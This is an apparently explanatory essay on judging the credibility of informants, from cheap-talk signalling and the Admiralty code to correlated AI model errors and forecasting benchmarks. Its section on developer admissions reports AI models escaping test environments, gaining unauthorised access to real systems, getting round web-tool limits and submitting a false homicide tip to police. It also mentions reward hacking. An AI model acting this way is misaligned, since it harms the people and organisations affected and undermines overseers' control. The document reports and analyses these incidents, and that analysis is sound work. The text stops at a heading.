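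An informant's comparison of its own abilities is easier to believe than a claim about one of them alone. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that an expert who would like to exaggerate everything can still make credible statements when exaggerating one thing means playing down another. A lawyer who says she is better at contracts than at tax gains contract work and loses tax work. She has little reason to lie about which she does better if both pay about the same, but a claim to be better at tax deserves more suspicion if tax work pays three times as much. An evaluator will therefore often learn more by asking an informant to rank its abilities than by asking whether it has any weaknesses.

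### Testing a stated limit as a prediction

An informant that says it is weak on X is predicting that its errors will be more common on X than elsewhere, and an evaluator can test this like any other prediction. Suppose a translation service says it is weak on legal documents. The evaluator picks 60 legal documents and 60 others at random, and has a bilingual lawyer check the translations without knowing what the service said about itself. He finds serious errors in 15 of the legal documents (25%) and 3 of the others (5%). The gap of 20 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors, so the stated limit is very probably real.

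If the error rate had been 5% for both groups, the service would have been too modest or trying to avoid difficult work. A rate of 25% for both would have been more worrying, because the admission would have been true but would have encouraged customers to trust the rest of the service's work, which had the same error rate.

Even a limit that passes the test may account for only a minority of the errors. If legal documents are 10% of the evaluator's work, then among 1,000 documents, about 25 legal ones and 45 others will have serious errors. She can avoid 36% of the errors by sending legal documents to someone else, but the other 64% are in documents the service gave no warning about.

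An admitted limit has to be specific enough to show in advance which questions it covers. An informant that says it struggles with "complex cases" can call any case complex after getting it wrong, so the evaluator should ask it to mark the complex ones before anyone checks the answers. She should also record how many it marks, because an informant that marks half of all questions at random will catch about half of its errors. An informant that controls its own effort can also make its prediction of failure come true by answering badly on purpose. For example, an employee who says he is hopeless at paperwork might do it badly to avoid being given more.

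### How listeners treat confident and modest informants

Whether an informant loses credibility by admitting uncertainty depends on its audience. In experiments published in 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to a witness who had been less sure. Price and Stone found in 2004 that people preferred confident advisers even when information about the advisers' past accuracy should have made them doubt that preference.

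Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference came from how easily people could check the adviser. They had people estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then suggested a ten-pound range. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%, and each was either right or wrong five times in a row.

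In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They then saw five more, this time with correct advice, no stated confidence and no feedback. Afterwards, they rated the adviser. Advisers who had been confident and wrong got the lowest average credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who had been unsure and wrong. Accurate advisers averaged 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if unsure.

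A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how far they moved, on average, from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

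When feedback was free, people mostly followed whichever advisers had been right, and the difference in how closely they followed confident and unsure advisers was too small to rule out chance. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers much more closely, whether or not the advice was good. They were also less likely to check confident advisers, whose errors would mislead them most. When feedback was sold for half of what a perfect estimate could earn, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought some, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

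Nearly all the participants were students, and few real advisers are wrong five times in a row at 95% confidence. The pattern still helps an evaluator judge how much influence an informant gave up by admitting doubt. An informant that expects no one to check its answers loses influence by saying "I'm only 30% sure", so the admission is fairly good evidence that the doubt is real. If it knows that the evaluator checks every answer, it loses less by admitting doubt, and a poor informant does better by hedging. The admission is then weaker evidence, but the evaluator can judge the informant by its answers instead.

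### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An adviser can also admit to having a reason to mislead. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such disclosure can leave listeners worse off. People generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers who had given a warning felt entitled to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to, since they expected listeners to discount their advice. Disclosure rules are nevertheless common because they seem to let listeners protect themselves. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes them.

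Suppose an adviser earns more when a client overestimates the value of a painting worth $2,000. If he doesn't disclose this, he says $2,300 and the client believes him. If he does disclose it, he says $2,800, and she subtracts $300 because she is more sceptical. Her estimate is then $500 too high instead of $300.

The same three researchers examined both reasons for exaggeration in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that disclosure can backfire. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a later experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect advised clients on the value of jars of coins. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

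Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the results conflict, and that feedback, penalties and social norms may reduce the harm outside the laboratory. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. A patient whose surgeon recommends surgery has no such clue, and the surgeon may sincerely believe the advice. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable. The evidence does not show that disclosure always backfires or that it is a cure.

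Hiding a conflict of interest wouldn't help an adviser's client. She can use the disclosure to decide whom else to ask or to change how she pays the adviser, which is safer than guessing how much to discount the advice. If the law makes every adviser disclose conflicts, disclosing isn't evidence that this one is honest, since a dishonest adviser would have given her the same form.

### Scoring an AI system that can say "I don't know"

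Language models often invent an answer instead of admitting they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some invented answers originate when a model first learns from large amounts of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once, or never, can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing.

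Most tests of AI systems give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes declines to answer. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", but judging by its instructions, that might earn less than a fair answer containing invented facts.

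Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The paper's own list of examples prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

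Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions with a threshold of 75%.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 20 | 72 | 72 − 24 = 48 |
| B | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78 | 78 − 66 = 12 |

B scores higher under the usual marking, but A scores much higher when each error loses 3 points. If the two do equally well on the 80 questions that A answered, B got 6 of the other 20 right, or 30%. Those extra guesses put B ahead of A only if the threshold is below 30%, and at 30% the two systems score the same. At a threshold of 90%, A scores zero, as would a system that declined every question. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold according to how much worse a wrong answer would be for her than no answer.

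An evaluator can also test whether a system declines the right questions by asking for its best guess on the ones it declined. If A gets 6 of those 20 right, it was right to decline them at a threshold of 75%. If it gets 18 right, it should have answered them. Kalai and colleagues suggest repeating a test with different thresholds. Suppose a system answers 90 questions at a threshold of 50% and only 70 of those at 75%. Its accuracy on the 20 it dropped should be between 50% and 75%. If it got only 5 of them right, it should have declined them at the lower threshold too.

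### Training models to state their doubts

Developers can also change what they reward in training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), rewarding only right answers often makes a model's stated confidence less reliable and increases its rate of wrong answers on other kinds of problems. Adding a Brier score for stated confidence to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this reward to the thresholds. Suppose a model states a confidence of p, and the developer counts its answer only when p is above the threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely and the points are scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average reward, after doubling, is:

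1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right
−p² if it is wrong

The score is one point for being right, minus the Brier score. A model that is 90% confident earns 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, it earns 0.19 or loses 0.01. The model does best by reporting its true confidence. A wild guess labelled as one earns almost nothing on average, so the model gains little by bluffing.

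These results are about training methods and don't show that a particular chatbot's doubts deserve belief. Rabanser and colleagues' tests of models released up to mid-2026 found better calibration in recent models, but not always better discrimination, so a model can sound modest overall and still be no less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" is worth using only after the evaluator has tried it on seed questions.

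### What developers admit about their own models

Developers are also informants about the systems they sell. They usually release a new model with a system card that describes its abilities and faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reports on safety tests, responses to prohibited requests, and "reward hacking" (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score). An outsider can compare the limits stated in such a document with what goes wrong later.

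A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 made this possible. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards had described both faults.

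That counts slightly in favour of the system cards. Naming a fault without saying how often it will occur, or in what work, is a vague prediction, and a card that lists enough faults will match almost any incident. Here, the company itself also judged that the cards matched what happened.

The number of incidents found also depended on the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search missed some runs with internet access. Staff noticed this in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and then found a fourth incident. They went on to scan about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

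The wider scan found the four known incidents again, which works like a test with four seed questions. But a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this one could have missed many others. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find. Using Claude to judge Claude is another risk, because the reviewer may excuse the same reasoning that led to the incident.

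An outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a further case. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside an independent report. An evaluator can compare the two accounts, which she can't do with a system card that only the developer could have written.

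### The false murder tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on less serious misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

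On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

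According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Most of the delay reflects weak monitoring, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Only the last nine days are relevant to how willing Anthropic was to report the tip, and it may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened.

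Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it marked as spam in the website's records. They might never have noticed it otherwise, so Anthropic admitted something embarrassing that it could probably have kept quiet. Such an admission is better evidence of candour than admitting something outsiders have already exposed.

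Anthropic's disclosure is weaker evidence for its judgment that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but without the names readers can't ask the organisations whether they agree. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved, so the agencies at least could object to a false account. The Philadelphia police, who did speak publicly, confirmed that no investigator had received the tip but took the matter more seriously than "minimal" suggests.

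An evaluator shouldn't rank developers by how many incidents they admit. A developer that has 20 incidents and finds 80% of them will report 16, while one that has 50 and finds 10% will report five and look safer. To compare them, the evaluator would need to know how many records each one searched, and how many incidents it caught when someone else planted them as a test.

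## Corroboration: judging the report separately from its source

An evaluator who has graded an informant still has to grade the report, because even a source with an excellent record is sometimes wrong and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. The evaluator usually does this by looking for other evidence that supports the report.

### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a system for judging reports separately from their sources during the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source's history and a number for the report's credibility.

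| Source | Report |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An F isn't worse than an E. It means that the source has too short a history to grade.

Suppose a dockworker whose past reports have mostly been true says that a submarine sailed last night, but aerial photographs from this morning seem to show it in dry dock. His report is a B5. The rater should base the 5 only on the photographs and other outside evidence. If she raised it to a 3 because the dockworker is usually right, anyone who used both grades would count his good record twice.

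The reader still has to combine the two grades, and the code provides no way to do this. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of the code based on Bayes' rule, treats the number as the probability of the claim before the report arrived, and the letter as the source's likelihood of reporting accurately. If the photographs leave a 5% chance that the submarine sailed, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises this to 19%, and one with a ratio of 20 raises it to 51%. A reader can't do this calculation from "B5" alone.

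The top grade doesn't fit the scheme, because confirmation by other sources is further evidence, not a starting probability. It may not be the highest grade in practice either. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked what a rater should do when a few sources confirm something highly improbable.

### How raters use the code

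Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army field exercise. Matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3, made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. Unrelated grades would have matched less often. If 86% of reports got a B and 86% got a 2, with no connection between them, 74% would be B2, but at most 76% would have matching grades. Either the raters let one grade influence the other, or the better sources sent more credible reports. In both cases, the second grade seldom added much information to the first.

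In a 2019 review, Irwin and Mandel suggest another reason why B2 is so popular. It presents a report as useful without making the rater seem overconfident or gullible.

Baker and Mace later compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's official answers. The officers differed from the school about half the time on the number, and much less often on the letter. A flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

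Samet tested 37 army captains who were finishing a similar course. He asked them to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and to use the remaining grade to estimate how likely each possible value of the missing one was. Ten captains treated the grades as unrelated, as the army manual required. The other 27 expected them to match. When he asked whether they could judge the two grades independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

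He also asked how likely a report with each pair of grades was to be true. Some of the average answers were:

| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Report 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| Report 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

Lowering the number by one grade had about as much effect as lowering the letter by two. The captains gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source a 75% chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source only 38%. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues did not find this unequal weighting among intelligence analysts in 2023, so it may depend on how researchers ask.

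Individual captains also varied widely around the averages. One took "fairly reliable" to mean right 40% of the time and another took it to mean 80%, much like Kent's colleagues with "serious possibility". When captains chose the likelier of two reports, their choice failed to match their own probabilities in about a third of cases, counting ties. Mandel and colleagues found that analysts' repeated judgments were least stable when the two grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1, which is when having two grades should help most.

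Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's measured record. Of his captains, 21 preferred a single scale and 16 didn't. Irwin and Mandel would replace the fixed scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context, while *From Unreliable Sources* recommends explicit Bayesian calculation.

A single probability is easy to act on but hard to revise. If the dockworker turns out to be a double agent, a colleague who has only the 19% can't remove the effect of his report. An evaluator can avoid this by recording how likely the claim was before the report, the report's likelihood ratio and how the source got the information. How the source got it matters because someone who repeats rumours accurately will still be wrong whenever the rumours are.

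### Police informants

American courts faced a similar problem when police asked for search warrants based on tips from unnamed informants. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), Houston officers had sworn only that a "credible person" had given them reliable information about drugs in Aguilar's house. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge needs to know how the informant learned about the drugs, which roughly matches competence, and why the police believe the informant is truthful, which roughly matches sincerity.

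In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court applied both requirements strictly. An informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking illegal bets on two telephone numbers, and agents had watched him visit an apartment with those numbers. The Court decided this wasn't enough, because the agents hadn't explained how the informant knew or why they trusted him, and visiting an apartment with two phones wasn't suspicious.

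The Court abandoned this strict test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of selling drugs. The writer said Sue would drive to Florida on May 3, leave the car there to be loaded with drugs, and fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back. The police knew nothing about the writer, so the letter failed both requirements.

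But a detective learned that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for May 5. Federal agents watched him arrive and go to a motel room registered to his wife. The next morning he drove north with a woman in a car with Illinois plates. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

The Supreme Court upheld the search. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges should weigh all the circumstances together, so strong evidence on one point can make up for weakness on another. He gave particular weight to the writer's correct predictions of what the couple would do, which are harder to get right than facts any neighbour could see. The Court later applied the same flexible approach to Aldo, the drug-detection dog. Massachusetts and Washington kept the older two-part test under their own state law.

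### What innocent details prove

Flying to Florida and driving home is legal, and critics of the decision could fairly object that the police had confirmed only the couple's travel plans, which a spiteful friend could have known. The writer had also wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that this error mattered because the writer had claimed the couple kept $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement, yet they had left the house unattended.

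An example with three possible writers shows how much such details are worth. At first, the police think the writer is probably a stranger who is guessing.

| Writer | Probability at first | Chance of getting the travel plans right | Probability after the police confirm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who knows about the drugs | 10% | 90% | 48% |
| Friend who knows the plans and invents the drugs | 10% | 90% | 48% |
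| Stranger who is guessing | 80% | 1% | 4% |

Confirming the travel plans makes it nearly five times as likely that the informant is an insider, so the innocent details are useful. But no number of correct travel details can raise that probability above 50%, because the friend would get them right too. To raise it further, the police need to confirm a detail that only an insider would know, such as where in Florida the drugs come from.

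The Court decided a clearer case in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. The police searched him and found one, but the Court unanimously ruled the search illegal. The shirt helped the police identify the man, but anyone at the bus stop could see it, so it didn't show that the caller knew about a gun. Finding the gun didn't make the tip any more reliable at the time the police acted on it.

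If a chatbot cites a medical paper for a claim about a drug, a user can easily think she has confirmed the claim when she has only confirmed that the paper exists. She still has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

### Two reports or one

Confirmation by a second source is worth much more if that source is independent. Take again the informant who affirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim that starts with a probability of 10%. One report raises it to 33%. If a second informant with the same error rates independently affirms the claim, the odds are:

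(1/9) × 4.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%

If the second informant merely copies the first, it would have said yes whether or not the claim was true. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 33%, even with fifty such copies.

Often the evaluator doesn't know whether the second informant copied the first. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, the probability that it says yes is 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio is 1.58, so a yes raises the probability of the claim from 33% only to 44%. If the second informant says no, it can't have copied, so she doesn't need to discount its answer. The ratio is then 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the probability falls from 33% to 6%.

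Agreement on a specific detail is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes/no question. *From Unreliable Sources* describes two people who say they have forgotten a seven-digit code and are only guessing. The chance that two random guesses would match is one in 10 million. If both people give the same number and the analyst can rule out other explanations, such as its being the number of a well-known taxi company, she has a reliable answer from two sources that were nearly worthless separately.

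*From Unreliable Sources* defines independence as the absence of information passing between the sources. That doesn't quite justify multiplying the likelihood ratios, which requires the sources' errors to be unrelated. If the claim is false, one source's mistake must not make the other's any more likely. Two drivers who have never met can still make related errors, because both can misread the same faded road sign.

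An evaluator should ask each source how it knows what it reports, and trace the answers back until they lead to a common origin or can't be traced further. Shared mistakes are especially useful for detecting a common origin. Two honest accounts will agree on many true details, but if both misspell a name in the same odd way, one probably copied the other or both used the same document. An adversary can also create several false sources that confirm one another, so many matching accounts are weak evidence until the evaluator knows where they came from.

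### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Like the drivers, AI models can make the same mistake without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how over 350 models answered multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on the other, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

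Errors in the answer key could explain part of this overlap. When the key is wrong, good models will all give the true answer and the tester will mark them all wrong. That would make their mistakes look more alike than they are. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the overlap, since nearly all pairs of models, good and bad, agreed more often than they would by chance.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula used earlier for related recession forecasts gives the effective number of independent votes:

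9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates as the panel would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

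These questions are partly matters of judgment on which people also disagree, and stronger models have since replaced most of the nine. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on a test with definite answers where the panel was 93% accurate. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two companies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that confident mistakes recurred across providers more often than chance would explain.

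How often all models fail on the same question depends on the test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models tried on a set of mathematics problems were wrong together on 5.2% of them, so even a user who always picked the best of the 17 answers would get at most 94.8% right. Each of 130 graduate-level science questions, however, was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. This is a counterexample to the idea that models always share blind spots, but it is weaker than it looks because the questions were multiple choice, and one of 52 models could easily get a hard question right by guessing.

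### Using one model to check another

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and a second model checks its answers. The checker generally approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its approval should raise the probability that an answer is right from 90% to 99%. But if the checker makes many of the same mistakes as the chatbot, it might approve 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and its approval would then raise the probability only to 93%.

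The evaluator therefore needs to measure how often the checker approves that particular chatbot's mistakes. She can give the chatbot seed questions, collect its wrong answers, and mix them with right ones for the checker to judge. Testing the checker on a different chatbot's mistakes may greatly overstate its reliability. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given.

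A rejection is still useful. In the example with shared misconceptions, the checker rejects only 8.5% of all answers, and 47% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of answers overall. So the user can have a person check the rejected answers first, as long as she doesn't treat approval as proof.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted the false claims that both accepted. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share they both accept is:

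p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% will. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which in this example would lower the share from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one model with another from the same family that accepts only 5% of false claims would instead lower it from 4.2% to 2.9%. In their data, from classifiers that read the models' internal workings, mixing families had little effect on shared errors, and with one of the two types of classifier it slightly increased them.

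An evaluator who has to choose should usually prefer a more accurate checker to one with a different brand name. Even better, the evaluator can use a check that doesn't depend on what a model has learned, such as running code or looking up a dose in the manufacturer's leaflet.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Sometimes the right answers won't be known soon enough to score the sources against them. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each source's error rates from the sources' answers alone. The method starts with the majority answer to each question and measures how often each source differs from it. It then re-estimates the most likely answers, giving more weight to the sources that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

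A simple case with three informants shows why this can work. They answer many yes/no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. The first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For each pair, let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the three values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the informants' errors are independent and they are better than chance, the first informant's accuracy, a₁, follows from:

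(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ is 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The evaluator has learned how accurate all three are without knowing any of the right answers.

Now suppose the first informant is still 90% accurate, but the second is 70% accurate and the third copies the second. The second and third always agree, and each agrees with the first 66% of the time. The formula now gives an accuracy of 100% for the second and third informants and 66% for the first, even though the first is the most accurate.

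AI models don't usually copy each other so completely, but their shared errors bias the method in the same direction. On the sentence questions in Kohli's study, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, worse than the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. On the dataset where it did best, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved. Statisticians have developed versions that allow for some dependence, but the evaluator has to know or guess which sources depend on each other.

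### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Other methods give informants a reason to be honest when there is no known answer to score them against. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards people for predicting accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

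Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to find right answers that most people miss. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others make this mistake, so they expect to be in the minority. If 35% of people say Philadelphia isn't the capital, but people predicted on average that only 18% would, "no" is surprisingly common, and the method selects it even though 65% said yes.

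The method requires many respondents who share a similar general picture of the world and treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. It can't help if nobody knows about Harrisburg, which is likely when every model on a panel has learned the same mistake. It can also pick a falsehood. If 35% of people believe a false rumour and everyone thinks only 18% do, the method picks the rumour for the same reason it picks the truth about Philadelphia.

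Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, uses one person's report to forecast another's. Suppose half the machines from a factory are faulty, and two inspectors each judge a machine correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one honestly reports a fault, there is a 68% chance that the other will too. The evaluator treats this 68% as the first inspector's forecast and computes its Brier score once the second has reported. The first inspector expects a score of 0.22 if she is honest and 0.35 if she reports the opposite of what she found. Lower scores are better, so she does better by being honest if her colleague is honest.

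However, if both inspectors agree to call every machine sound, each scores 0.10, which is more than they would score by reporting honestly. Later versions remove this incentive by comparing how often inspectors agree about the same machine with how often their reports on different machines match. These versions still can't be used to distinguish careful inspection from a shared shortcut, because inspectors who both copy the factory's own label without testing anything will also agree about each machine.

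In proxy scoring, which Witkowski and others proposed in 2017, the evaluator scores a forecast against a good estimate of the probability, such as the crowd's average, instead of waiting for the outcome. This works if the estimate is right on average and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, one forecaster says 70% and another says 50%. If the crowd's estimate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the forecasters' average squared errors against it are 0.01 and 0.05. The first forecaster's error is lower by 0.04, the same gap expected when scoring against real outcomes.

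But if the whole crowd has read the same misleading article and says 50%, the worse forecaster gets a perfect score and the better one gets 0.04. Proxy scores are still a sensible temporary measure, because closeness to the crowd was the best early sign of skill among the volunteer forecasters described earlier.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a more limited method that doesn't assume independence. The evaluator writes pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which must be true. She gives each claim separately to two models. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, so she can count these shared mistakes without knowing which claim is true. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The evaluator counts only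 those six, so she knows that both models accepted at least 6% of the false claims.

The other four errors leave no contradiction, because at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Finding no contradictions therefore doesn't rule out shared errors, and the evaluator still needs some known answers to check for them.

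## Reading a track record in practice: AI forecasters against the best humans

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Alexander believed him, and the story may well be true, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general because a founder whose AI had lost the $35 would have had little reason to mention it.

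Better evidence came two weeks later, on July 16, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's public contest comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The paper's claim of parity started a dispute in which each side had real data.

### How ForecastBench works

Each round has 500 yes/no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so answers can't leak to the AI systems as they can in a backtest. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. For each market question, entrants in the main tournament also get the site's probability, or price, from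 ten days before forecasts are due.

Entrants answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due. If the market says 70%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard then converts each forecaster's average to a scale on which higher is better:

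Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

Here B is the forecaster's average adjusted score plus the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. A forecaster with a B of 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, gets an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute introduced this index in March 2026 and at first called it strictly proper, but corrected that claim in an addendum to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 if they report 70%, but 70 if they report 100%. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears because the square root applies to the average score.

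### What the institute claimed

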